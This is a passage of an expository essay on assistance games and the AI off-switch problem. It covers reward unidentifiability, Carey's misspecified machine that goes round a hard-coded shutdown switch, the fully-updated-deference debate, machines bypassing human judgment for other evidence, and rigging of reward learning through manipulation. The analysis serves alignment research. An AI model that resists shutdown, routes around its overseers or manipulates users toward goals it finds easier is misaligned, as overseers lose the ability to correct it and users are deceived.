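Watching her beforehand won't tell the machine whether she is rational if its prior gives each reward function the same probability as its negative, whatever the planner. Nothing she does in the café or at the switch then changes q. For example, the machine has seen her order the surprise lunch for years. If θ₁ and θ₂ were the only possible reward functions, her orders would be evidence that she is rational, because the lunch is worth 1 on average under both and a perverse customer would have skipped it. But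 a perverse customer with −θ₁ (fish −10, curry +8) or −θ₂ (fish +8, curry −10) would also order it, since it is worth −1 on average to her.

With that prior, the machine obeys a press whenever q is above one half. The threshold was higher before because the machine had a belief about the action that didn't depend on trusting her. Here it infers her tastes only from her behaviour, so reversing the planner reverses everything it infers about them.

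With a different prior, her behaviour can change q, but only as far as the prior allows. Suppose the designer makes θ₁ and θ₂ together nine times as probable as their negatives. Her orders then raise q from 0.5 to 0.9, where it stays. The increase comes from the designer's sensible assumption that people usually like the lunches they buy, which the machine didn't learn from her orders.

Program length is a poor substitute for such an assumption. With a prior that halves the probability for each extra bit, q is 2/3 if the reversed planner's program is one bit longer than the rational planner's, and 1/3 if it is one bit shorter. Only the first value is above 0.65, so whether the machine obeys depends on a detail of the programming language.

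### Less absurd reversals

A designer might reasonably give a tiny probability to the hypothesis that a human is perverse about everything, since hardly anyone is. Milder versions are harder to dismiss. A planner can be rational about lunch, money and friends but wrong about one thing, such as when to press an off switch, and people do panic at unfamiliar machinery. Theorem 1 allows such a planner. Years of sensible behaviour elsewhere are evidence against it only if the machine assumes that good judgement in those areas carries over to the off switch.

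People who want opposite things can also make the same choice, without either acting perversely, if their beliefs differ too. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who calls Bob's bet in poker while holding a very strong hand. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and believe his hand is even better because he seems confident. The two possible reward functions are exact negatives of each other. Similarly, a person who switches off a machine may want its plan to fail, or may want the plan to succeed but wrongly believe it is failing.

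The same ambiguity can give a machine a reason to change the person it serves. Armstrong and Mindermann model a machine that can alter someone's behaviour and isn't completely sure whether the new behaviour reveals what she wants. Suppose ordinary service is worth 10, and the machine could instead use advertising to make her crave bread, which it can supply without limit. If there is a 1% chance that the craving reflects her true wants, in which case the bread is worth 1,000, and otherwise the result is worth 5, the advertising has an expected value of 14.95. If the person already makes mistakes, the machine may not need this gamble, since it can gain by making decisions for her. Armstrong and Mindermann present this as the downside of Milli and colleagues' argument for disobeying irrational orders.

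### The burden on the designer's prior

All these cases depend on the machine's prior, which Neth presumes is as hard to specify correctly as the reward function. Neth concludes that the off-switch game fails at the task it was designed for.

Neth doesn't argue for that presumption at length, and in general it is too strong. A hand-written reward function has to be right from the start, whereas a prior only has to give the truth a fair share of probability, because evidence can then correct it. But evidence can correct the prior only about things that behaviour can reveal. It never changes the odds between a pair and its reverse, so the designer has to supply those odds, which requires a judgement about the planner as well as the reward.

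Neth generalises the point into a dilemma for anyone who wants to prove that AI will be beneficial. Strong assumptions, such as that the machine always updates by Bayes' rule and has perfect access to what people want, support strong theorems that may not apply to any machine anyone builds. Weak assumptions apply to many machines but prove little. Setting q to 1 is a strong assumption that restores Theorem 1 of the off-switch game, but a machine that starts with it can never learn that it is false.

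### A machine that is confident and wrong

A machine can also fail to defer because its model is misspecified, meaning that the model excludes the truth. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) shows the effects of misspecification in a series of small games.

In each game, the human's reward function contains a number θ, equally likely to be 0 or 1, which only she knows. The machine can take a safe option worth 1 or carry out a plan worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. She recommends actions, and the machine decides. The machine models her as almost perfectly rational, with less than a 1% chance of choosing at random. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, in which case the machine calculates the plan's value as 2 + 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and 54 if θ is 1.

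A machine with the error prefers the plan to the safe option whatever the value of θ, so nothing she tells it about θ changes its choice. In 5% of games the error is present and θ is 1, and she loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to the average. Since she can gain at most 2 in any game, no policy of hers has a positive expected value. The highest expected value she can achieve is −1.05.

Carey then adds an off switch that the machine can reach on the way to carrying out the plan, with shutdown worth 0:

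| Version of the game | What a faulty machine does when θ is 1 | Can the human expect a positive value? |
|---|---|---|
| The machine decides whether to obey a shutdown order | Ignores the order | No |
| Engineers hard-code obedience to a shutdown order | Shuts down | Yes |
| Hard-coded, but the machine can go round the switch | Goes round it | No |
| The same, plus a reward of 100 for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a machine without the error | No, the value is 0 |
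| Shutdown pays what the machine would otherwise expect, and going round costs it 0.01 | Shuts down | Yes |
| The same, but going round earns it 0.01 | Goes round the switch | No |

With hard-coded shutdown, the human can simply recommend the safe option and order shutdown if the machine doesn't take it. A working machine takes the safe option, worth 1, and a faulty one shuts down, worth 0, so the average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. She can raise the average to 1.45 by using what she knows about θ, letting the plan go ahead when θ is 0 and following the simple policy only when θ is 1.

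The hard-coding helps because it doesn't depend on the machine's calculations being right. But the machine still plans with the wrong reward function and assigns some probability to a slightly noisy human ordering a shutdown, so it goes round the switch when it can. Rewarding the machine for shutting down is a fragile remedy, since a change of 0.02 in the value of going round the switch determines whether the human can avoid the loss of 50.

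Unlike a machine with an unidentified reward, Carey's faulty machine receives strong evidence that its formula is wrong. But it gives the correct formula zero probability, so it interprets every order that contradicts its own formula as noise. If it had given the correct formula a prior probability of 1%, a recommendation to take the safe option followed by an order to shut down would have raised that to about 98%. Each of those instructions is very likely under the correct formula when θ is 1, and has less than a 1% chance under the faulty one.

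A machine that cannot identify the reward may have considered the truth possible from the start and updated correctly. Its uncertainty is justified, and neither it nor anyone else can notice an anomaly, because a pair and its reverse predict the same orders equally well. Engineers can look for Carey's fault by checking how well a machine predicts people, but a machine whose prior favours the reversed pair will pass that check.

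Prediction checks can even miss ordinary programming errors. Milli and colleagues proposed letting a robot act on its own judgment only if its model would have predicted the orders it received. Carey imagines a machine whose program treats two different actions as the same and always performs the worse one. When the human orders the better action, the order registers as the one the model predicted, so the machine passes the check and keeps performing the worse action.

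### How much harm a slightly wrong human model does

Every model of a person is wrong to some extent. If small errors in the model caused only small errors in the inferred reward, designers could improve their models step by step and expect the inferred reward to become more accurate. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) finds that small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward in some cases, but large ones in others.

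Hong and colleagues' pessimistic theorem concerns tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any set of recorded actions and any assumed model of the human, there is a true human arbitrarily close to the model for whom the inferred reward is badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest that the candidate rewards allow. They construct this human by changing the model's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data, and they consider it unlikely that a human's differences from the model would coincide with the data this way in practice.

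Their optimistic theorem bounds the expected squared error in the inferred reward parameters:

expected squared error ≤ (2/c) × (average gap between the true and assumed behaviour)

The gap is a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another), averaged over the states the person visits. The constant c measures how sharply the probability of her behaviour falls as the reward parameters move away from their best-fitting values.

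In the experiments, the error in the inferred reward did shrink as the model of the human improved. In one test, ten people played a spacecraft-landing game while the machine tried to infer where the landing pad was. The players often crashed because they misjudged gravity. When the machine assumed near-perfect play, it misread where they were heading. Its estimate improved steadily as its model got closer to how they really played.

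This result offers no guarantee when the reward is unidentified. Hong and colleagues assume that the correct reward is unique, and set identifiability aside as a separate issue. The theorem requires a positive c, but none exists if two reward functions predict the same behaviour, because the probability of that behaviour doesn't fall between them in the sense the theorem requires. A better model of the human then makes better predictions but may not bring the machine any closer to what she wants.

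*Human irrationality* (2021) compares machines that know how a simulated person is irrational with machines that assume everyone is Boltzmann-rational. The wrong assumption does far more harm to the inferred reward than the irrationality itself. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because a larger one is too far ahead for her to consider. A machine that assumes she is Boltzmann-rational infers that the distant reward can't be much better.

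Mistakes about what a person could have chosen can be worse still. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a shopper who has no way to judge a cheaper package on its merits. A robot that doesn't realise this learns that she values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, under her true reward function, her choice is the worst of the options the robot assumes she had, and the robot becomes more confident in the opposite reward. A robot can therefore infer a reversed reward just by mistaking her options, without considering that she might be perverse.

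Skalse works out exactly which errors the standard models tolerate. A machine that assumes someone is Boltzmann-rational can still find the best actions for her in the environment where it watched her, provided she sometimes tries every action and chooses the best ones most often. The distribution of her mistakes doesn't matter. If the machine also has to rank the other policies, it can be wrong only about her noise level. The assumption that she is perfectly optimal tolerates no errors. Under all the standard models, a wrong discount factor, or a wrong model of what she expects her actions to lead to, can make the machine misidentify the best policies. Her errors therefore cause few problems for finding the best actions in the same environment if she is usually right, but q leaves open whether she is.

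### Assumptions that could break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann remain hopeful despite their theorems, because people constantly judge what others want and where others go wrong, and their judgements often agree. The theorems apply to people too, so people must share assumptions they didn't learn from watching behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as roughly rational and which desires are plausible. They hope that a few such assumptions, together with enough data, would let a machine infer the rest.

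A modest assumption might be enough for the off switch. In the example, the machine only has to be 65% sure that a press means what it appears to mean. But the designer has to state the assumption so that it also covers new machines, new plans and frightened operators, not only people who are perverse about everything. Excluding known bad explanations one at a time is unlikely to work. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a designer who ruled out the three degenerate pairs would still face mixtures of them, such as a planner that is indifferent in some states and greedy in others.

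In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) objects that assistance games already make the normative assumption that a person's values take the form of a utility function, and that estimating this function from behaviour only moves the gap between facts and values into the choice of model. That is a fair description of what a normative assumption does, but it counts against the approach only if the assumption is a bad one. Spizzirri argues separately that it is, because values such as liberty and equality may have no common measure.

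Evidence from a person's brain might reduce the need for assumptions. If engineers could read the procedure Alice follows at the poker table, they could see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But they would still have to know which part of the procedure represents her chance of winning. The brain doesn't label its parts, and even if it did, the engineers would need to know that the labels were accurate.

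Another approach is to learn how people plan from tasks where everyone knows what they want. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), which accepts Armstrong and Mindermann's result, describes earlier work of this kind. In one driving task, researchers estimated people's skill by assuming that nobody wants to hit obstacles. The machine can then apply what it learned about planning to other tasks, provided that people plan in the same way when the reward is unknown, but a person's skill at avoiding obstacles is weak evidence of whether she will use an off switch wisely.

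*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tried to learn people's biases from their behaviour across many similar tasks. Hong and colleagues summarise it as concluding that this is difficult without prior knowledge. Armstrong and Mindermann considered an early version a promising start. It began with a planner close to ordinary noisy rationality and adjusted it to fit the data. That starting point is a normative assumption, and it keeps the machine away from the reversed planner, at least at first.

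Researchers continue to refine models of human error. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) studies the human ratings used to train language models, and adjusts the assumed level of rationality to each answer a person gives. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier attempts to learn people's errors assume fixed behaviour, although people improve with practice. Both papers make the planner more realistic, but neither provides a way to distinguish a planner-reward pair from its reverse.

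Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a related result about people who misperceive outcomes. Suppose a user repeatedly chooses between options that succeed 60% and 40% of the time, but overlooks half of all successes. She learns and chooses exactly as an unbiased user would if the success rates were 30% and 20%. An observer who sees only her choices and doesn't know the true rates therefore gets no evidence about which case is true.

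Intervening helps the observer detect some biases. If the observer secretly turns an option's successes into failures, an unbiased user eventually abandons it, while a user with strong confirmation bias, who reads failures as successes once she is confident, keeps choosing it. But the observer learns nothing from this test about a user who merely overlooks successes, because she sees failures the same way anyone else does. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether watching alone could reveal confirmation bias. Their model has no off switch, but it does show that some errors stay hidden even when the observer can interfere.

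A designer who distrusts every specific assumption may prefer a very broad prior, one that gives some probability to every reward function and every kind of human error. Such a prior would have kept Carey's faulty machine from failing, but Carey considers it impractical. Exact reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable, so engineers would have to use shortcuts, and none of these could contain a mistake that matters. Neth adds that no known method can perform exact Bayesian updating efficiently in general, even for networks of yes-or-no variables. A machine that isn't certain it will update correctly can sometimes expect to do better by refusing free information, so it may have no incentive to consult the human at all.

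Even with unlimited computing power, a broad prior would involve a trade-off. Including more explanations of behaviour makes it less likely to leave out the true one, but also admits more planners under which pressing the switch is a request to carry on. The designer still has to decide how much probability to give each of these planners.

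## What the machine does to learn more, and when it stops asking

A machine that doesn't know which dish the customer likes can propose an order and wait for her verdict. It can also ask her what she wants, watch her eat, or look up what she orders elsewhere, and then decide for itself. It may learn as much from any of these as it would from her pressing the switch, and none of them requires it to obey her.

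### Good's theorem

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared their theorem with one about free information, named after the statistician I. J. Good, who proved it in a 1967 note. Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why people should prefer a probability based on more evidence when one based on less is also correct relative to its own evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea back through a 1954 book by Leonard Savage and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

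Suppose an agent must choose one action a from a fixed list and can first make a free observation with several possible results e. Good's theorem is the inequality

Σ P(e) · max E[U(a) | e] ≥ max Σ P(e) · E[U(a) | e]

where the sums run over results and each maximum is over actions. On the left, the agent sees the result and picks the best action for it. On the right, it picks one action for all results, which amounts to choosing without looking. The left side can't be smaller, because an agent that has looked is still free to take the same action every time. The two sides are equal only if some single action is best whatever the result.

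In the café that lets customers choose their dish, the machine can order fish, curry or nothing. Fish is worth +10 and curry −8 under θ₁, which has probability 0.6, and these values are swapped under θ₂, which has probability 0.4. If the machine orders fish without asking, it expects 2.8. If it asks a customer who always answers correctly and then orders what she likes, it gets 10, so the question is worth 7.2. Deferring on the fish order gives the machine exactly the same information but is worth only 3.2, because a customer who stops the order gets no lunch.

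Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, lists the assumptions behind the proof. Making the observation must not itself lower the agent's utility. It also must not change what the agent is observing or the actions available afterwards. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure. The agent must also be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action. Finally, the theorem holds in Savage's version of decision theory but fails in evidential decision theory, which rates an action by how good the news of having taken it would be. Such an agent may refuse to look inside a box, even when looking would not itself lower its utility, if looking would lead it to a choice that is a bad sign about the contents.

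For an assistant, most of these assumptions are doubtful. Questions take up people's time, a machine can change people's preferences while learning about them, and, as Neth argued, the machine may not be certain that it will update correctly. The theorem also calculates the expected gain from evidence using the agent's own probabilities, so a machine that has ruled out the truth still expects to gain from evidence.

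### Questions that could change the choice

A question is worthless in Good's sense if every answer leads to the same action, however much the answers would reveal. Suppose the machine also doesn't know which of four napkin colours the customer likes best, and the café has only white ones. Asking about colour would yield 2 bits of information, while asking about the dish would yield 0.97. The machine asks about the dish, because only that answer could change the order.

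An assistant learns the reward function while acting, rather than learning it first and acting on it later. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) says that when inference and automation are separate phases, the machine gathers information without regard to what it will need for acting. An assistant that does both at once can reduce its uncertainty where its decisions depend on it, a point the paper credits to Shah and co-authors (2020). *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) adds that reward-learning methods mostly treat feedback as a way to answer queries, which leaves the task itself unchanged. An assistant's proposal can move the task forward as well as teach the assistant something, and evaluating it takes the user some effort.

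An assistant of this kind deliberately does not distinguish between many reward functions. If fish is worth either +10 or +4, it never finds out which, because it would order fish anyway. A question might have settled which, so the reward is not strictly unidentified, but the machine's posterior is as spread out as if it were. The difference matters when circumstances change. If the price of fish rises by 6, the machine has a reason to ask which value is right, whereas if the reward were truly unidentified, no question would help.

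The machine also stops asking when the expected benefit of an answer is less than the value of the time lost by asking. Let p be its probability that the customer likes fish, with p at least one half. A correct answer is worth 18(1 − p) on average, because without it the machine would choose the wrong dish with probability 1 − p, and the wrong dish is worth 18 less than the right one. If asking wastes time worth 0.5, the machine asks only while p is below about 97.2%. At 98% it orders without asking, even though by its own estimate it has a one in fifty chance of being wrong. If the wrong dish were worth −800 instead of −8, it would keep asking until it was about 99.94% sure.

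*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar rule for assistants built on large language models. The agent picks the question that would most reduce the uncertainty relevant to its decision, and asks it only if the expected information outweighs the burden of the interaction. It can't find out what an underspecified request meant by looking things up, and it wastes a question if it asks users about facts they may not know. The survey also separates clarification from deferral, because an agent that asks for clarification keeps control, so the user's answer informs it without giving the user a veto.

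Unreliable answers make the stopping point harder to calculate. Suppose the customer names the wrong dish 10% of the time, independently each time. One answer raises the machine's expected payoff from 2.8 to 8.2. If she says "fish", p rises to 0.93. One answer of "curry" would then lower p only to 0.6, which is too little to change the order, but two would lower it to 0.14. A machine that looks one question ahead therefore stops here, while one that plans further ahead asks again even if each question lowers its payoff by 0.5.

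So a machine may stop asking because it knows enough, or because nothing it could ask would help. At p = 0.98, it loses 0.36 on average because of what it still doesn't know. In the café where it can observe only orders of surprise lunches, p stays at 0.6. There it loses 7.2 because it doesn't know enough about the new menu, and observing one more order would not reduce that loss. In both cases it stops observing and orders whichever dish has the higher average value.

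### Fully updated deference

Critics of assistance games argue that a machine's ability to keep learning gives it a reason to resist shutdown. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* is the main statement of this argument. The online encyclopedia article presents the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Eliezer Yudkowsky works on AI safety.

In its example, a machine gives probability 1/3 to each of three utility functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃. No single outcome is close to the best for all three. The machine also believes that people's behaviour roughly follows whichever function is correct, so that people left to themselves achieve something fairly good according to that function. The machine starts to optimise mostly for U₁ and sees its programmers approach the shutdown button. It concludes that U₁ is wrong and gives U₂ and U₃ probability 1/2 each.

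Arbital compares the policies open to the machine. Suppose the machine can score 100 by pursuing the correct function, 0 by pursuing a wrong one, and 50 by dividing its efforts equally between U₂ and U₃. People working without the machine score 60, and collecting enough evidence to identify the correct function lowers the machine's score by 5.

| Policy | Value if U₂ is correct | Value if U₃ is correct | Average |
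|---|---|---|---|
| Continue with U₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch to U₂ | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Switch to U₃ | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Divide its efforts between U₂ and U₃ | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Shut down and leave it to people | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Avoid shutdown, learn which is correct, then pursue it | 95 | 95 | 95 |

Without the last row, the machine's best option is to shut down, because people pursue the right goal even though they are weaker optimisers. The case for shutdown gets stronger as the number of candidates grows. If a hundred were equally likely and the machine divided its efforts among all of them, it would achieve 1, so shutdown would be better as long as people could achieve more than that.

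In the last row, people lose their advantage because the machine can learn what they know about the target and is still more capable than they are. Extra candidates help people here only if they greatly increase the reward lost to learning. With these numbers, the machine shuts down only if that loss is more than 40. The café example has the same structure. The machine gets 10 by asking and then ordering, and 6 by letting the customer decide about fish.

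The machine can resist human interference before it finishes learning. Arbital argues that if it can predict that it will eventually want to act without interference, it has reason to secure its ability to do so now. Its present uncertainty would then make a sufficiently capable machine no more corrigible than a fixed utility function would.

### Exhausted evidence without certainty

Arbital considers and rejects an unidentified reward as a solution. If the machine can't find out whether U₂ or U₃ is correct, the last row of the table is unavailable, and the machine gets 50 by staying on and 60 by shutting down.

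The 60 in both columns depends on people doing different things in the two cases. If they do, the machine can learn from their behaviour. If they would do the same thing in both cases, the result must be worth 60 under both functions. A machine at least as capable as people could then produce that result or a better one, so 50 was too low an estimate of what it can achieve without learning. Shutdown is not the best option whether people's behaviour differs or stays the same.

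This reasoning does not cover the case where people would discover what they want only if the machine were gone, perhaps because its help makes them lazy or its presence changes what they try. Their choices after a shutdown would then follow the correct function, and the machine could not predict those choices from anything it observed while running, so shutdown would have a value that the machine couldn't get by watching. But the machine would need to believe this about itself, and to believe that stepping back without shutting down would not be enough.

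When no observation can resolve the machine's uncertainty, Arbital concludes that the machine has no incentive to defer and acts on the average. The formula for an uninformative answer in the off-switch game gives the same result. In *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post that includes an exchange with Russell, Yudkowsky says the machine stops exploring when it no longer expects to gather evidence that would resolve its uncertainty, even if it isn't absolutely certain.

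A machine therefore stops learning sooner when behaviour cannot identify the reward. When behaviour can identify it, the machine might go on asking for years, because each answer narrows the possibilities a little. The machine watching orders of surprise lunches has learned almost all it can from them after ten days, and p is still 0.6.

### Whether the fault lies in the prior

In that exchange Russell again grants that a machine with no possibility of further information could maximise the mean utility, but he writes that a machine will generally act cautiously, ask permission and observe more. The two sides therefore disagree about what a machine will do when it can still get more information.

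One of Russell's objections is that "keep observing" is an action like any other. In the off-switch game, the machine would propose observing to the human and accept her decision, unless it was already certain what she would decide. Russell asks what the issue would be if observation were guaranteed to be harmless. If observing uses scarce resources or blocks train tracks, the machine should be unsure that people will allow it, so it has a reason to ask.

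This works with a rational, informed human. If staying on is worth 95 to her and shutdown 60, she lets the machine continue, and if she refuses, the machine learns that its estimates were wrong. It works less well if she can make mistakes. Suppose the machine is sure of the 95 and the 60, and expects her to refuse by mistake 10% of the time. Asking permission to stay on then has an expected value of 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5, which is less than 95, so the machine stays on without asking. It is certain only about which policy is better, and may still not know whether U₂ or U₃ is correct.

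Russell's main objection is to the machine's prior. The blog post illustrates MIRI's argument with a machine whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It asks which colour they like, kills them, and makes the paperclips red. Russell answers that such a machine is certain of a terrible utility function. That could happen only if its designers had given every function without paperclips a probability of zero. On this view, the example only restates the point that a machine with a fixed objective won't want to be switched off.

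The reply can also cover a machine that learns which of U₁, U₂ and U₃ is correct. Its refusal to shut down is then good for people by their own standards, since they get 95 instead of 60. The refusal harms them only if the machine is mistaken, in which case the fault lies in the prior or in the machine's reasoning, so "fully updated deference" is not a separate problem. Russell adds that a small error in the prior might be tolerable. If the prior excludes the true function but includes one that is 0.1% different, people would still get at least 99.9% of the possible value, probably far more than they could achieve unaided.

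This is the right diagnosis of the paperclip machine, but the reply depends on the prior being right, and people wanted an off switch partly in case it was wrong. Greater intelligence wouldn't fix a bad prior, because the prior partly determines what the machine counts as a mistake.

Yudkowsky replies to Russell that under any rule for learning human values that anyone can state today, the AI would stop gathering evidence when it expects to lose more than it gains by continuing, and would be left with an average far from true human values. A perfect rule would produce what he calls an aligned sovereign, an AI good enough that nobody needs to correct it. It still wouldn't be corrigible, and if its programmers had left out one line of code, it wouldn't let them add it.

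Russell and Yudkowsky are closer on whether having a machine learn values is progress. Russell compares it to writing a square-root algorithm instead of guessing the root of a trillion-digit number, and objects to the claim that this merely moves the problem. Yudkowsky agrees that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves. According to the blog post, the crux is whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of human utility that nobody can correct.

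An unidentified reward can produce such a model without the bad prior Russell describes. The machine in the café didn't rule out θ₁ or θ₂, and it updated correctly. But if the customer likes curry and no available answer would reveal it, the machine orders fish and she gets a lunch worth −8. Russell's argument about near misses doesn't cover this case either, because θ₁ and θ₂ predict the same orders of surprise lunches but differ by 18 on the value of fish.

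A more modest defence is that assistance games could be a useful stopgap while the machine still has much to learn, which may be a long time. Its uncertainty could make it cautious during that time, and better models of human psychology might arrive fast enough to keep its best guess acceptable. How long the stopgap lasts depends on the evidence still available for the decisions the machine faces. Where behaviour can't identify the reward, that evidence may run out almost at once.

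### Learning from another source

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conceded that a machine might disable its switch in order to learn from another source. The fish order shows when it would. Suppose again that the only alternative to fish is no lunch. If the customer decides wrongly 10% of the time, deferring to her yields 6 − 9.2 × 0.1 = 5.08. Suppose the machine could instead consult a source, such as a record of her reactions to earlier meals, that always reveals the correct value but lowers the payoff by 0.5. It would then order fish only when she likes it, for an expected value of 6 − 0.5 = 5.5, so it gains 0.42 by bypassing her.

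| Customer's error rate | Deferring | Using the other source | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 5.5 | Defer |
| 5% | 5.54 | 5.5 | Defer |
| 10% | 5.08 | 5.5 | Use the other source |
| 30% | 3.24 | 5.5 | Use the other source |

Without the other source, the machine deferred to the customer as long as her error rate was below 35%. With it, the limit falls to about 5.4%. A cheaper source lowers the limit further, and if the source costs nothing, the machine bypasses her whenever there is any chance that she errs. If she errs 10% of the time, the machine still chooses an imperfect source over her at the original price, provided the source errs less than about 4.6% of the time.

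The machine also would not consult the source and then leave the human the final say. Once it is certain of the value, the chance that she makes a mistake is a reason not to defer to her.

Access to another source of evidence also changes which rewards are unidentified. The customer's orders of surprise lunches can't separate θ₁ from θ₂, but her expression when the lunch turns out to be fish probably can. So a machine with an unidentified reward has good reason to look for new kinds of evidence, which are worth up to 7.2 in the café with a free choice of dish. If it finds some, it learns what she likes and no longer needs her decision. If it finds none and her answers are uninformative, it acts on the average. It has a positive incentive to defer only while her decision is informative and no better source is available.

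*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that an agent pursuing a goal will treat a human override as a setback. It exempts machines that are uncertain about their objective for good reason and correctly model humans as the source of that objective. An override has no value as a correction to a machine that treats its goal as settled. The exemption fits assistance games as researchers usually define them. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, for instance, the assistant observes only the human's actions. But an assistant that can read its user's messages or study millions of similar people may not need her permission to find out what she wants.

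### Rigging the learning process

Good's theorem also assumes that observing something does not change it, an assumption that Costello's test of the match violated. A machine that learns its reward from people may be able to affect what they tell it. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study what happens when a machine maximises a reward function while still learning which one to maximise.

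Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts that parent's answer as the goal. Becoming a banker earns a reward of 10 if banking is the goal, and becoming a doctor earns 1 if medicine is. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child asks the mother, because her answer sets an easier goal. They point out that this isn't really learning, since the child chooses the goal by choosing whom to ask.

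A learning process is riggable if the machine's behaviour can change the probability-weighted average of the reward functions it might end up with. A process is uninfluenceable if facts about the world settle the reward function and the machine only discovers it. If the child knows that the parents agree but not what they will say, asking either one only reveals their shared answer. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes still allow manipulation. For example, suppose a coin toss decides whether a machine plays white or black at chess, and the machine is to be rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. White's victory is the goal half the time either way, so the process is unriggable. But the machine makes the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

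A machine with a riggable process may even accept a guaranteed loss. If asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 whichever career is right, the child still asks her, because that yields 10 − 1 = 9, while asking the father yields 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process would lead to such behaviour under some relabelling of its reward functions.

They also trained simple agents in a small grid with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south, the father one step away and the mother two. Each step carried a penalty of 0.1. The standard agent adopted the first answer it received and stayed at fifty-fifty if it asked nobody. The second agent's goal was whatever the mother would say if asked. They scored both agents against that goal.

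| What the agent expects | Standard agent | Its own estimate | Its true reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four pairs of answers equally likely | Asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

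The middle row shows a different reason for a machine to stop asking. The agent can predict the answer, but it avoids the question because hearing "doctor" would replace a goal that is half banking with one that yields much less reward.

The second agent uses a repair that Armstrong and colleagues explain with an example. If a machine is told to maximise the reward function that someone will write and put in an envelope in an hour, it can write one itself. The repair is to tell it to maximise what someone would have written if nobody had switched it on. Writing its own message then gains it nothing, because that message is no evidence of what the person would have written. The repair also makes it harder for people to correct the machine later. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while the machine runs is almost certainly riggable, so designers would have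 to settle a great deal in advance.

Shah objected that assistance games already have the protection they need. *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, a forum post written in response, quotes his main point that a CIRL game has a true but unknown reward function by construction. An optimal policy therefore gains nothing by rigging the learning process relative to the game's own prior. In the café example, whatever the machine asks, its probability for θ₁ after the answer will average 0.6, the same as before. If it pressures the customer into saying "fish" regardless of her tastes, a correct model of her gives that answer probability 1 under both reward functions, so p stays at 0.6 and the machine wastes a question worth 7.2.

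That defence is sound for an optimal policy with a correct model, but the difficulty then lies in getting the model right. The forum post argues that a machine needs assumptions connecting behaviour to preferences before it can update. A rule such as "start at fifty-fifty and believe whatever the programmer says" resembles Bayesian learning, but a machine that can influence the programmer can rig it. In a similar exchange in the comments on another post, *This should cause CIRL to have motivated and manipulative learning*, one side argued that it is enough for people's values to be fixed before the machine's first action. The other replied that this is hard to arrange and that most proposed methods of learning values violate it.

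People's values may give weight to what they later say, even if those values are fixed in advance. For example, patients care about consenting to an operation, so a machine that maximises their true reward has a reason to talk them into consenting. This persuasion involves no rigging, but whether it is acceptable depends on details of the reward function that ordinary behaviour may not reveal.

Suppose the customer now asks for curry, which the kitchen makes badly, so it would be worth only 4 to her. The machine could talk her into wanting fish. Fish would be worth +10 under a reward function based on what she wants when the food arrives, and −8 under one based on what she wanted before anyone manipulated her. The two reward functions predict the same behaviour as long as nobody has manipulated her. Asking whether she minds being persuaded won't help if she would object under either. The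 machine talks her into fish if its prior gives the first reward function a probability above two thirds.

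## Changing the interaction so that behaviour says more

The customer's orders of surprise lunches don't show whether she likes fish (θ₁) or curry (θ₂), but this is due to the menu as much as to her. If the café sold fish and curry separately, one rational order would show which she prefers. A designer can therefore try to shrink the equivalence class by changing what the machine observes. The methods for doing this all assume that the kind of planner is known, so they can't distinguish a planner–reward pair from its reverse.

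### Choosing the tasks

In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017), a machine observes the same person in many tasks. Her reward in each task is θ* + R, and she always acts optimally for it. The term θ* is unknown to the machine and stays the same across tasks, like a driver's concern for pedestrians. R is the known reward for the particular task, such as parking the car.

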